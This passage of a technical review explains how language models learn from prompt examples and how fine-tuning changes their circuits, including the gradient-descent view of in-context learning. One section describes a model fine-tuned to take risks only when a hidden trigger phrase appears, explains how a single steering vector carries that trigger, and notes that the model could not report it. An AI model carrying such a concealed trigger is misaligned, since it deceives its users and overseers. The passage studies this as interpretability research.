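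The name "learning heads" may overstate what these heads do. They attend mostly to the query rather than to the examples, so they may express a distinction the model already makes. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. In Llama 2 70B, the internal states of queries from different classes were almost as easy to separate without examples as with them. The examples mainly helped later layers align this separation with the label words.

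Arbitrary labels also change which heads matter. When Yang, Cho and Inoue replaced the usual labels with arbitrary ones, removing the recognition heads had little effect. Results for labels like "positive" and "negative" may therefore not apply to arbitrary ones like "foo" and "bar."

### A lookup table inside the prompt

Removing heads shows which ones a task needs but not how they work together. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traced how information flows between tokens in Gemma 2 2B on five tasks, including naming capitals, and accounted for at least 90% of the model's performance. The final step, in which the last position gathers information from the examples, explained only part of that performance. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) had outlined a similar process for classification, in which the model encodes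 each example's text, merges it with the label token, and later retrieves the label.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out the details for arbitrary labels. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in their base versions, which have had no training as assistants. In the example above, the process is roughly:

1. At each label, about twenty writer heads in the middle layers store the class of the preceding sentence. The first foo now carries the information "complaint", and bar carries "praise".
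2. At the last arrow, other heads represent the class of the new sentence, "a tedious mess".
3. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers compare this class with the class stored at each label. They attend to the labels that match and copy them to the arrow.
4. The last layers turn what the readers have copied into a high logit for foo.

Gao and Gao call the residual stream at a label token a "slot". It works like an entry in a lookup table, with the sentence's class as the key and the label as the value. These correspond to the reader heads' keys and values.

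This account makes a testable prediction. Swapping foo and bar throughout the prompt should affect the answer through the values, while replacing a sentence with one of the other class should affect it through the keys. Gao and Gao measured the answer by its margin,

M = log p(correct label) − log p(other label)

In Qwen3-4B, swapping the labels reduced the margin by 7.18 nats, and changing one sentence reduced it by 2.87. They then copied only the values or only the keys at the label tokens from the changed prompt into the original, for the eight readers that distinguished the classes most sharply:

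| Change to the prompt | Effect of copying the values | Effect of copying the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped throughout | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | +0.10 | −0.55 |

The effects are much smaller than the totals because eight heads are only a small part of the group. Across all heads in layers 21 to 29, the values at the label tokens carried 86% of the effect of swapping the labels. In a control, replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. So the class of an example's sentence affects the answer, but apparently little else about the sentence does.

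The lookup can store a new pairing, but it seems to need a distinction the model already represents. Some rules, such as those based on a word's third letter, failed however many examples the prompt contained. The models did not represent these distinctions in a simple (linear) form at the last arrow. When Gao and Gao added a class signal by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. They had to place the signal at the examples that matched the query, which reveals part of the answer. Still, the test shows the later steps work once the class is available.

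This supports the suspicion that learning foo and bar is an advanced form of recognition.

### Opening the lookup and holding it back

Attention weights must sum to one, even when the prompt has nothing worth reading. The readers put their spare attention on the first position, which researchers call an attention sink. Suppose the prompt has N labels, n of which match the query. The share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels is then

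m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

L is the attention score of a matching label and S is the sink's score, both relative to a non-matching label. The term r covers all other positions. If two of four labels match, and L = 2, S = 4 and r = 0, the matching labels together get 21% of the attention. If S falls to 1, they get 76%.

The models seem to control the lookup mainly by changing S. In Qwen3-4B, sixteen heads in the early layers detect labels that have occurred before. Later heads combine this information into a signal at the last arrow, which Gao and Gao call the gate. When they added this signal to prompts in which every label was different, S fell relative to L by 1.75 to 3.65 in three strong readers. The gate also fits the model's behavior, since the model retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time with one example per class, but 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six.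 Most text contains no examples to learn from, so a model without a gate would often insert labels where they don't belong.

The sixteen heads only partly explain the gate. Removing them moved the signal about halfway to its level in prompts without repeated labels, and the researchers don't know where the rest comes from. The attention formula, with constants fitted to twelve-example prompts, predicted attention well when each class had only one example but overestimated it for prompts with eighteen examples. Each reader seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, so additional examples mostly divide it further.

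Another 24 heads, the brakes, counteract the readers' bias toward labels near the end of the prompt by reducing the model's preference for the most recent label. Removing the brakes nearly tripled the margin, adding 1.39 nats compared with 0.22 for removing random heads, but the model then preferred whichever label came last. A larger margin therefore doesn't always mean better learning.

No single head is essential. Removing any one head changed the margin by at most 0.14 nats, while removing twenty readers together reduced it by 0.74. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin, but amplifying them even more could not make up for removing the other seventeen.

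The other two models follow the same steps, but their heads are arranged differently. In Qwen3-4B, two heads carry 40% of the effect of changing the query's class, while in SmolLM3 and Llama the effect is spread over many heads. Llama's gate is much weaker, so Llama still gives a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen. In terms of the four claims, the models share an algorithm, but its components differ in number, strength and location.

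Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified were sufficient. At the last arrow, they replaced the output of every other head with its output on a comparable prompt. With arbitrary labels, the final set of 189 heads, out of 1,152 in Qwen3-4B, produced a larger margin than the full model, because many of the replaced heads normally reduce that margin. The result depends heavily on the choice of replacement. In an earlier version that used average outputs from ordinary text, the identified heads did no better than random ones. Gao and Gao left everything before the last arrow unchanged, so the test covers reading from the slots but not writing to them.

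### Examples against word meanings

With ordinary labels instead of foo and bar, the meaning of the words also affects the answer, and it can work against the examples. To separate the two, Gao and Gao gave the models the same examples with the natural labels and with those labels swapped. If R is the part of the margin that follows the examples and P is the part that follows word meaning, then

M_natural = R + P and M_swapped = R − P

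so R is half the sum of the two margins, and P is half their difference. In Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35, which gives R = 2.87 and P = 2.52. The examples only just outweighed the meaning of the words.

| Model | R (examples) | P (word meaning) | P/R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, base | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
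| Qwen3 8B, base | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.92 |

Even the smallest model had readers, brakes and a working gate. Both parts of the margin grew with model size, but R grew faster. This could explain why large models follow swapped labels and small ones mostly do not, as Wei and colleagues found. A change in the balance between existing components would be enough, without any new ones. The total effect of heads that suppress word meaning also grew, from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest.

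Adding examples to a prompt may work in a similar way. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* studied abstract rules that apply to arbitrary tokens, in three model families. The circuit was active before the models became accurate, and the causal contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold as the number of examples rose from one to ten.

### The same heads after instruction tuning

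The last row of the table comes from a more direct test of how later training affects this circuit. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B has the same architecture as the base model but was trained further to act as an assistant. Gao and Gao had found 189 heads in the base model, and they tested the heads at the same locations in the tuned model without searching again.

With arbitrary labels, the model still did at least as well with only these heads as with all of its heads, but it lost the ability when left with a random set of the same size. Removing these heads hurt performance as much as removing every head. The base model's gate signal still pointed in the right direction on all 144 prompts tested.

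With ordinary labels, R and P both grew to about 2.5 times their previous size, and their ratio barely changed. The researchers had predicted that only P would grow. The 189 heads kept 79% of R in the tuned model, compared with essentially all of it in the base model, but the uncertainty interval for the tuned model is wide, from about 58% to 98%.

A general increase in confidence would also multiply R and P by the same factor, without any change specific to this task, but it is probably not the whole explanation. With two kinds of arbitrary label, removing all the heads reduced the margin by 0.69 and 0.95 nats in the base model and by 0.60 and 1.00 nats in the tuned model. If training had just scaled up every margin, these reductions should have grown too. Gao and Gao also found stronger braking outside the 189 heads. Removing the other heads in layers 16 to 27 raised P by 4.9 nats in the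 tuned model, compared with about 2 nats for a similar removal in the base model.

In a separate experiment, they used LoRA to fine-tune the base model on prompts with examples. They expected this to strengthen the brakes, but after 400 training steps the brakes were about as strong as before, while removing the readers did about three times as much damage as it had before training. So here too, training changed how much the model relied on heads it already had.

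Both results come from a narrow task, classifying short sentences into two classes with at most twelve examples. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and only one of the models was instruction-tuned. Gao and Gao did not study instructions or refusals, so the results do not show whether a harmful behavior learned from a prompt would bypass safety training.

They also don't show that a trained-in rule uses this circuit, because the tuned models still had examples in their prompts. Without examples, the prompt has no label tokens for the writers and readers to use. A model fine-tuned to answer a bare "a tedious mess ->" with foo could share at most one part of the circuit, the heads that represent the new sentence's class at the arrow.

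## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Fine-tuning might redirect an ability the model already has, or it might build a new one. Either could also disturb other abilities that depend on the same weights. Researchers compare models before and after training to find out which of these happens.

### Old abilities under a small change

An early comparison used models whose workings the researchers knew in advance. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used Tracr, a library that translates a short program into transformer weights. They built a model that counts how often one letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number q:

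count(b) = count(a) + q

A model can get all of these examples right by counting a's as before and adding q, but this fails on strings where the relation doesn't hold. Jain and colleagues call this kind of addition to an existing ability a wrapper. They also trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, so that the models had to learn to count instead of having the ability built in.

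The old abilities usually survived fine-tuning. A linear probe, a simple readout from the activations, could still recover the original answers. Removing a few weights or neurons often returned the model to its original task. When an ability seemed gone, a few steps of training on the original data brought it back. For the antonym rule, a permanent "give the opposite" signal on top of intact antonym machinery would be this kind of wrapper.

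However, the design of these experiments made wrappers likely. The researchers designed some of the data so that the old ability nearly solved the new task, and they fine-tuned with learning rates well below those of pretraining. They found supporting results in language models trained on simple stories, but those models are also small.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 7B, a full-sized language model, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Their prompts described seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and ended with "Box F contains the", so the model had to name the object. They traced this ability to 72 attention heads. The heads pass along the position of the relevant box in the prompt, and the last group uses that position to find and copy the object.

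The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy with all heads | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

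Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. In the arithmetic models, the original heads alone did better than all of Llama 7B. Copying these heads' activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama also improved its answers, so the models' internal states were still compatible. Most of the improvement came from better information about position.

But the original heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that arithmetic training added. Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on the two arithmetic models and found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72. Training therefore strengthened the old circuit and added to it. The search covered only attention heads and treated every MLP as part of the circuit, so it could not detect a change in which MLPs matter.

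The arithmetic data contained no boxes, and tracking boxes requires using information from the prompt. This result, like the finding that the heads for arbitrary labels remained after instruction tuning, shows that an in-context ability can keep its components through further training. It does not show where a model stores a rule it learns during that training.

### Erased or no longer selected

If a fine-tuned model becomes worse at an old task, it may have lost the skill, or the prompt may no longer activate it. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, used function vectors to distinguish these cases. They treat the function vector as a hidden variable θ that stands for the task:

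P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | θ, x) P(θ | x) dθ

The first factor describes how well the model does a task once θ has selected it, and the second describes which task the input selects. Damage to either would lower the score.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks, usually five, and tested older abilities along the way. One test was HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. In one case the score had fallen to 39.5, and subtracting the function vector of the latest training task from the activations raised it to 49.1. In another experiment, adding the original model's function vector for HellaSwag raised the score by 7.3 points on average. Neither intervention changes the weights, so the fine-tuned model must still have had some of the skill.

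Some scores recovered during later training. Llama 2 7B's score on counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after the second training task, then rose to 122% two tasks later, although all the training tasks were about summarizing text. Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

Their training method favored this result. They applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention heads, which left the MLPs unchanged. If the MLPs do much of the computation after a task has been selected, this training could do little to erase that computation. The interventions also restored only part of the lost performance, even though the researchers reported results from the best of five layers.

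Fine-tuning all the weights can change the function-vector heads much more than in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, where the set of important heads shifted only slowly. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Only two of the ten most important heads were the same afterwards, and the old and new function vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.28. After training on translation, three heads were the same and the cosine similarity was 0.58. Besides training all the weights, Adila and colleagues used a smaller model and a learning rate ten times higher than Jiang and colleagues did, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

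Accuracy on an older test, WinoGrande, also fell to nearly zero after this training, probably because the model had stopped answering in the expected format. The researchers counted only exact matches with the correct answer, so a change in format would hide any skill the model still had. Losing the skill alone should have left accuracy at about half, because each question has two options and the model could guess.

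### Training as a constant vector

If fine-tuning mainly changes which ability the model uses, adding a single vector might have the same effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on cases where a model uses facts that its training data imply but never state. In one dataset, a model learned distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and the researchers tested whether it could then name the real city and answer questions about it. In another, a model learned to consistently choose either risky or safe options, and they tested whether it could describe its own attitude to risk.

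They applied LoRA to the MLP in a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. For an input x, LoRA adds BAx to the MLP's output, which could point in a different direction for every token. In practice it was close to

BAx ≈ c(x)·v

where v is a fixed direction and c(x) is a number that sets the strength. The direction was almost the same for tokens from the training data and from an unrelated text about the Battle of Trafalgar.

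Wang and colleagues then trained a steering vector directly, without LoRA. This generalized at least as well as LoRA, except on a dataset with a hidden trigger. For the codenames, they added the vector only at the tokens of the name. One direction they extracted from a model trained to be cautious was closest to output tokens such as "cautious" and "lowering", which suggests that training used a representation of caution the model already had.

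A constant vector can also produce behavior that depends on the prompt. In the dataset with the trigger, a model learned to take risks only when a certain phrase was present. A single vector, always added at the last token, was enough for almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. A likely explanation is that the vector v changes the queries of later attention heads:

q = W_Q(h + v)

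The changed query can match the trigger's key, so the heads attend to the trigger when the prompt contains it. When the researchers restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working. The model did not learn to report that it had a trigger with either LoRA or the steering vector.

Training only one layer makes a simple solution, such as a constant vector, more likely. On the city and function tasks, LoRA on all layers fit the training data but mostly failed to generalize. A constant vector is therefore sufficient for these behaviors, and one restricted form of training produces something close to it, but unrestricted fine-tuning may do something else.

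### Vectors with the same effect and a low cosine

Wang and colleagues tested the obvious candidate for a codename's vector, the average activation for the real thing minus the activation for the codename. They used anonymous numerical functions, such as one that divides by four, and cities. This vector worked well in early layers, but for the functions it had a very low cosine similarity with the vectors they had trained. Retraining the same vector from different random starting points also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

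This is possible if later layers respond to only part of a vector. Suppose they respond to u and ignore everything perpendicular to it, and two training runs produce

v₁ = u + n₁ and v₂ = u + n₂

If u has length 1, and n₁ and n₂ have length 3 and are perpendicular to u and to each other, then v₁ and v₂ have a cosine of only 0.1, even though they have exactly the same effect. The trained vectors could instead work through different pathways, and their cosines can't distinguish these explanations. A low cosine between a prompted model's state and a fine-tuned model's state is therefore weak evidence that the two work differently, unless it is lower than the cosine between two training runs.

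### Vectors with a high cosine and different features

A high cosine can be misleading too. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks separately and compared the activations before and after. Chopra also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary. Its 262,144 features were learned from the model before fine-tuning.

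| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

All the values are cosines between the original and the fine-tuned model. Even a cosine of 0.96 leaves room for a sizable change in the activations, though they seem almost unchanged. If the new activation has length 1, the part perpendicular to the old one has length 0.28, and a behavior could easily depend on a part that small.

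The lower cosines for the features don't necessarily measure how much the model's computation changed, though. A feature counts as zero until it passes a threshold, so a small shift can turn it on or off. The autoencoder may also work less well on activations it wasn't trained on. Adding random noise of the same size for comparison would have helped separate these effects from meaningful changes, but Chopra did not do this.

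Chopra also argues that safety training is unusual because it mainly disrupts early layers, with 30 changed features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method lists the ten most disrupted features for each unusually disruptive direction of change, so these counts mean that three directions passed a statistical threshold in layer 7 and one in layer 22. By the cosines in the table, refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did. This is too little evidence to conclude that safety training works in a different part of the model.

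### A drift that fine-tunings share

Two models can also show similar internal changes just because both were fine-tuned. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) trained 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each to show a different trait, such as honesty or a tendency to acquire resources. For each version, it measured the average change in layer-31 activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of these changes had positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84, including pairs for behaviorally opposite traits. About 52% of each change's length lay along a shared axis.

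To see what this does to a comparison, write each direction as

dᵢ = m + sᵢ

where m is the shared drift and sᵢ is the change specific to trait i, perpendicular to m. If dᵢ has length 1 and m has length 0.52, then

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = 0.27 + sᵢ·sⱼ

Two traits with unrelated changes would have a cosine of 0.27, far above chance for vectors with thousands of dimensions. Two mildly opposed changes, with sᵢ·sⱼ = −0.2, would still have a positive cosine of 0.07. A researcher might take either value as evidence that the traits share machinery.

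Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning can instead understate their similarity. If only the fine-tuned model has the drift, the cosine similarity will be lower even when the task-specific changes are identical. A better comparison would include a model fine-tuned on an unrelated task and a prompt of similar length about something else, to measure how much of the similarity is unrelated to the rule.

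Removing the shared axis did not make behaviorally opposite traits any more opposed in the activations than random pairs. This may be because opposite behaviors don't correspond to opposite directions, or because the average activation at one layer on neutral prompts is too crude a measure.

The cause of the drift is also uncertain. In separate behavioral tests on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with assistant training, the average change across fine-tunings moved the model toward its base version. Across 24 traits, this change correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions. So arbitrary fine-tuning may partly undo assistant training. But Hunter and colleagues measured the activation axis in a base model, which had no such training to undo. The drift in that model may instead come from something the training sets share, such as the style of their answers.

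### Damage to learning from examples

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at using examples in its prompt. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on five classification tasks, Jiang and colleagues found that its HellaSwag score without examples had fallen from 57.9 to 47.4. With five examples, it had fallen from 59.0 to 24.2, about the same as guessing among the four options, so adding examples now lowered the score. In all 21 combinations of model and training sequence, the change in average score on four older tests was worse with examples than without.

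Keeping the function vectors stable prevented most of this damage. Jiang and colleagues penalized changes to the outputs of the function-vector heads, and used a second penalty to keep the model's answers close to those it gave with the task's function vector added. On a slightly larger set of tests, Llama 2 7B's average few-shot score after training on the classification tasks was 53.2 with these penalties and 27.7 without them, compared with 54.4 before the training.

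Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, worked out mathematically how such damage can arise. They studied one layer of linear attention on tasks of the form y = w·x plus noise, where w is a different list of d numbers for each task. In the simplest case, in which the input's coordinates are independent and have variance 1, the pretrained model's prediction from n examples is

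ŷ = (1/(n+1)) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The factor xᵢ·x comes from the queries and keys, and measures how well example i matches the new input. The values supply yᵢ. The prediction is zero with no examples and approaches w·x as the number of examples grows.

Now suppose that training on a single task w₀, without examples in the prompt, adjusts all the weights. One set of weights that minimizes the loss gives

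ŷ = (1/(n+1)) [w₀·x + Σᵢ(w₀·xᵢ + yᵢ/k)]

where k can be any positive number. Without examples, this gives w₀·x, the best possible answer. But the comparison xᵢ·x has disappeared, so the layer gives every example the same weight, whatever the new input is. As the number of examples grows, the first term shrinks and the others average out to zero. The model then fails even on the task it was fine-tuned for.

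Training only the value weights avoids most of this, because it stores w₀ there and leaves the comparison alone. For five input dimensions, a signal of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.1, the formulas give these squared errors on the fine-tuning task:

| Weights trained | No examples | Very many examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| All | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Values only | 0.32 | 0.11 |

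Lee and colleagues trained small networks, which closely followed the theory. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on humanities questions. Training all the weights improved the model's answers when the prompt contained no examples but worsened them when it contained seven. Training only the value matrices brought a similar improvement and preserved few-shot accuracy. When they also trained on prompts with examples, few-shot accuracy rose on the humanities questions but fell on science and mathematics. The theory leaves out MLPs, multiple layers and ordinary softmax attention, so it is a possible but unconfirmed explanation for what happens in large models.

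This kind of damage suggests that in-context learning and trained-in behavior depend on some of the same weights, though not necessarily the same algorithm. In the linear model, a single attention layer handles both, but the pretrained version compares the examples with the new input, while the fully fine-tuned version averages over everything. The damage occurs because fine-tuning replaces the first computation with the second.

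The training prompts probably matter as well. Both groups saw the damage after training on prompts without examples, which gives a model no reason to keep using examples. When Gao and Gao fine-tuned a model on prompts that contained examples, it relied more on the heads that read the labels.

### When training needs new parts

The amount of new machinery that fine-tuning has to build depends partly on the task. Adila and colleagues measured the effective rank of weight changes in the MLPs, roughly the number of independent directions a change uses. The high-rank changes were mostly in early layers for entailment and in middle to late layers for translation. Training on mathematical word problems produced high-rank changes in almost every layer, especially the early ones.

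They also added new parts to the model by duplicating the neurons in its MLPs and halving the output weights so that its answers stayed the same. They then usually trained only the copies. This worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the new tasks, with almost no loss on WinoGrande. On entailment, expanding more layers mainly made learning faster, whereas on mathematics it also improved the final result. Harder tasks therefore seem to need more new capacity. Still, the copies started with the old neurons' weights, so even the new parts built on what the model had learned in pretraining.

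Fine-tuning seems most likely to reuse an existing circuit when the model already has the necessary ability and the training method allows only small changes. A demanding task or aggressive training of all the weights can add more heads to the circuit or change the ones that matter. Reuse and change can also occur together, as in the arithmetic models, which kept the old circuit for tracking boxes and added about a hundred heads to it.

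A model fine-tuned on antonyms should therefore mostly reuse what it already has. The closest case to foo and bar is "City 12345", a name that nothing before training connected to a real city. That link was as arbitrary as the one between foo and complaints. A vector at the name's tokens could supply it, and the model's knowledge of the city was already in its weights. Training a model to label complaints "foo" may work the same way, but none of these studies tested that directly.

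## When a prompt acts like a change of weights

Fine-tuning can work much like adding a fixed vector to the activations, and so can a prompt. Some researchers argue that a model given examples in its prompt in effect trains on them, with activations playing the role of weights. In-context learning and fine-tuning would then use the same algorithm, even if different components carried it out. The argument was first made mathematically, for very simple networks. In November 2026, two researchers tested a related idea on real language models by having other AI models write the effect of a prompt into the weights.

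### Attention as a step of training

The best-known argument comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent is the usual training procedure of adjusting all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Suppose a prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each x is a list of numbers, and the task is to fit a linear model y = Wx. The loss is half the average squared error:

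L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after this step is

ŷ = ΔW x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

A linear attention head, whose attention weights need not sum to one, computes the same sum if its query is x, its keys are the xᵢ and its values are the yᵢ multiplied by η/N. Suppose the two examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, and η = 2. One training step gives W = (2, 3), so the prediction for (1, 1) is 5. The attention head also gets 5 without computing W, because the new input matches each example with strength 1 and the head adds 2 and 3. In Lee and colleagues' analysis of fine-tuning damage, the formula for the pretrained layer is the same step with a learning rate of n/(n+1).

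Von Oswald and colleagues checked whether training finds this solution. They trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks, each with a freshly drawn W, ten examples and ten numbers per input. The layer's error matched that of one gradient-descent step, and its weights were the same as the constructed ones, apart from rescalings that make no difference. Networks with several layers behaved like several steps of gradient descent. They could also do better than plain gradient descent, because they learned to transform the inputs between steps.

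Later work strengthened the theory for these networks. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves the claim in its title for one layer of linear attention. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the account to classification with ordinary softmax attention, which may perform a version of gradient descent that uses a similarity function to compare inputs.

The construction assumes attention without softmax, a regression task, and tokens that each contain both an input and its answer. Language models don't meet these assumptions. Von Oswald and colleagues partly removed the last assumption by presenting evidence that trained transformers first combine each input with its answer in an early layer. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

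This result also doesn't show that learning in context resembles fine-tuning. The training here changes the small linear model, W, which exists only implicitly in the activations, while fine-tuning changes the transformer itself. A transformer could run gradient descent on a small internal model while reading its prompt and still have little in common with a fine-tuned version of itself.

### Whether language models do this

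The construction proves that some transformer weights perform gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) mainly object that pretraining on ordinary text might never produce such weights. The networks in the theory train only on sequences of inputs and answers, from the same family of tasks that researchers later test them on, whereas language models learn to use examples as a by-product of predicting text.

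They also object that the constructed weights look nothing like real ones. In a model with vectors as long as LLaMA 7B's, the construction would need over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and far fewer of LLaMA's are even close to zero. This objection seems weak because, as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction. Two matrices without any zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros.

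The effect of example order is a better argument against the equivalence. Gradient descent on a batch averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. In LLaMA 7B, changing the order of eight examples in the prompt changed the output probabilities considerably. Order mattered more in the prompt than in fine-tuning, even with training methods that are themselves sensitive to order. This rules out an exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent. In-context learning could still be a similar process distorted by something else, such as the bias toward recent labels that Gao and Gao found in the heads that read labels.

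Shen and colleagues also compared outputs directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the same one to eight examples that they put in the prompt, then compared the ten most likely next tokens. The fine-tuned and prompted models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompted runs with the examples in different orders. But models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also mostly shared few tokens, so the low overlap may reflect how erratic fine-tuning is with so little data. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified only 42% of news articles correctly, compared with 69% after 512 examples.

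The researchers also tested the idea of a small internal model by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, and again found a clear gap. Choosing that matrix was an informed guess about where such a model might be, since trying every subset of the weights would be impossible. The experiments do not settle whether a language model performs something like gradient descent on some tasks. The researchers concede that the hypothesis they tested, equivalence for any pretrained model and any task, may be too strong.

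### Training or a vote among neighbors

A simpler possibility is that the model looks for the examples most similar to the new input and copies their labels. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with two conventional classifiers that used the same examples. One, a nearest-neighbor classifier, chose the most common label among the examples. The other, logistic regression, used gradient-based training to fit a linear boundary between classes. For each text, the researchers picked the most similar examples from a large collection, so even their most common label was useful evidence.

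The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when all answers match and 0 when they match only as often as chance would predict. With ten example news articles, GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.87 with the nearest-neighbor classifier and 0.84 with logistic regression. They conclude that in-context learning is closer to nearest-neighbor classification than to logistic regression.

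The difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. These figures come from 50 test texts, so 0.03 corresponds to about one answer. For Llama 3.1 8B with 20 examples, the order is reversed in the average over the six datasets, with 0.56 for nearest neighbors and 0.61 for logistic regression. The classifiers also used different information. The nearest-neighbor method used examples selected by a neural network's measure of similarity in meaning, whereas logistic regression used only which words each text contained.

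The two hypotheses are also closer than they sound. In the formula for one training step,

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

each example votes for its own answer, with a weight that depends on its similarity to the new input. Softmax exaggerates the differences between these weights, which brings the result closer to a vote among the nearest examples. The lookup that Gao and Gao traced for foo and bar also fits this description, since heads attend to examples of the same class and copy their labels. Gradient descent becomes clearly different only after many steps. If an example appears twice in the prompt, a vote counts it twice, but a linear model that already fits the example perfectly learns nothing from the second copy.

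Both classifiers were poor models of in-context learning when the examples were not very relevant. On movie reviews with ten examples, GPT-4o-mini got 92% right and the nearest-neighbor classifier 72%. The language model can already tell praise from criticism, so it doesn't have to learn the distinction from the ten examples, as the classifiers do.

### An exact change of weights for one query

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument, which does not assume linear attention or regression. It proves that removing a prompt and suitably changing the MLP's weights leaves the output of a transformer layer exactly the same.

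The prompt C reaches the last position only through attention. Let A(x) be the attention output there when the model sees only the query x, and A(C, x) the output when it also sees the prompt. The MLP then multiplies this vector by its first weight matrix, W. We want a change D that makes up for the missing prompt:

W A(C, x) = (W + D) A(x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides gives

D A(x) = W (A(C, x) − A(x))

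Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

D = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

Multiplying D by A(x) confirms this, because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals |A(x)|² and cancels the denominator. D is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, like the simplest task-vector matrices in Dong and colleagues' theory.

Suppose W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 2). The prompt has added (0, 2) to the attention output, and W turns this into (2, 2). Then

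D = (2, 2)ᵀ(1, 0) / 1 = [[2, 0], [2, 0]]

With the prompt, W A(C, x) = (1 + 2, 2) = (3, 2). Without it, (W + D) A(x) = [[3, 1], [2, 1]] (1, 0)ᵀ, which is also (3, 2). The rest of the MLP receives the same input in both cases, so the output is identical.

D reproduces the prompt's effect exactly for the query it was computed from, but it is not a stored rule that applies to other queries. For another query with A(x′) = (0, 1), D multiplied by (0, 1) is (0, 0), so the changed weights give (1, 1), the same as the original weights without a prompt. If the prompt also adds (0, 2) to the attention output for this query, the prompted model gives W (0, 3)ᵀ = (3, 3) instead. Similarly, if a prompt teaches antonyms, the change computed for "big" might do nothing for "ancient".

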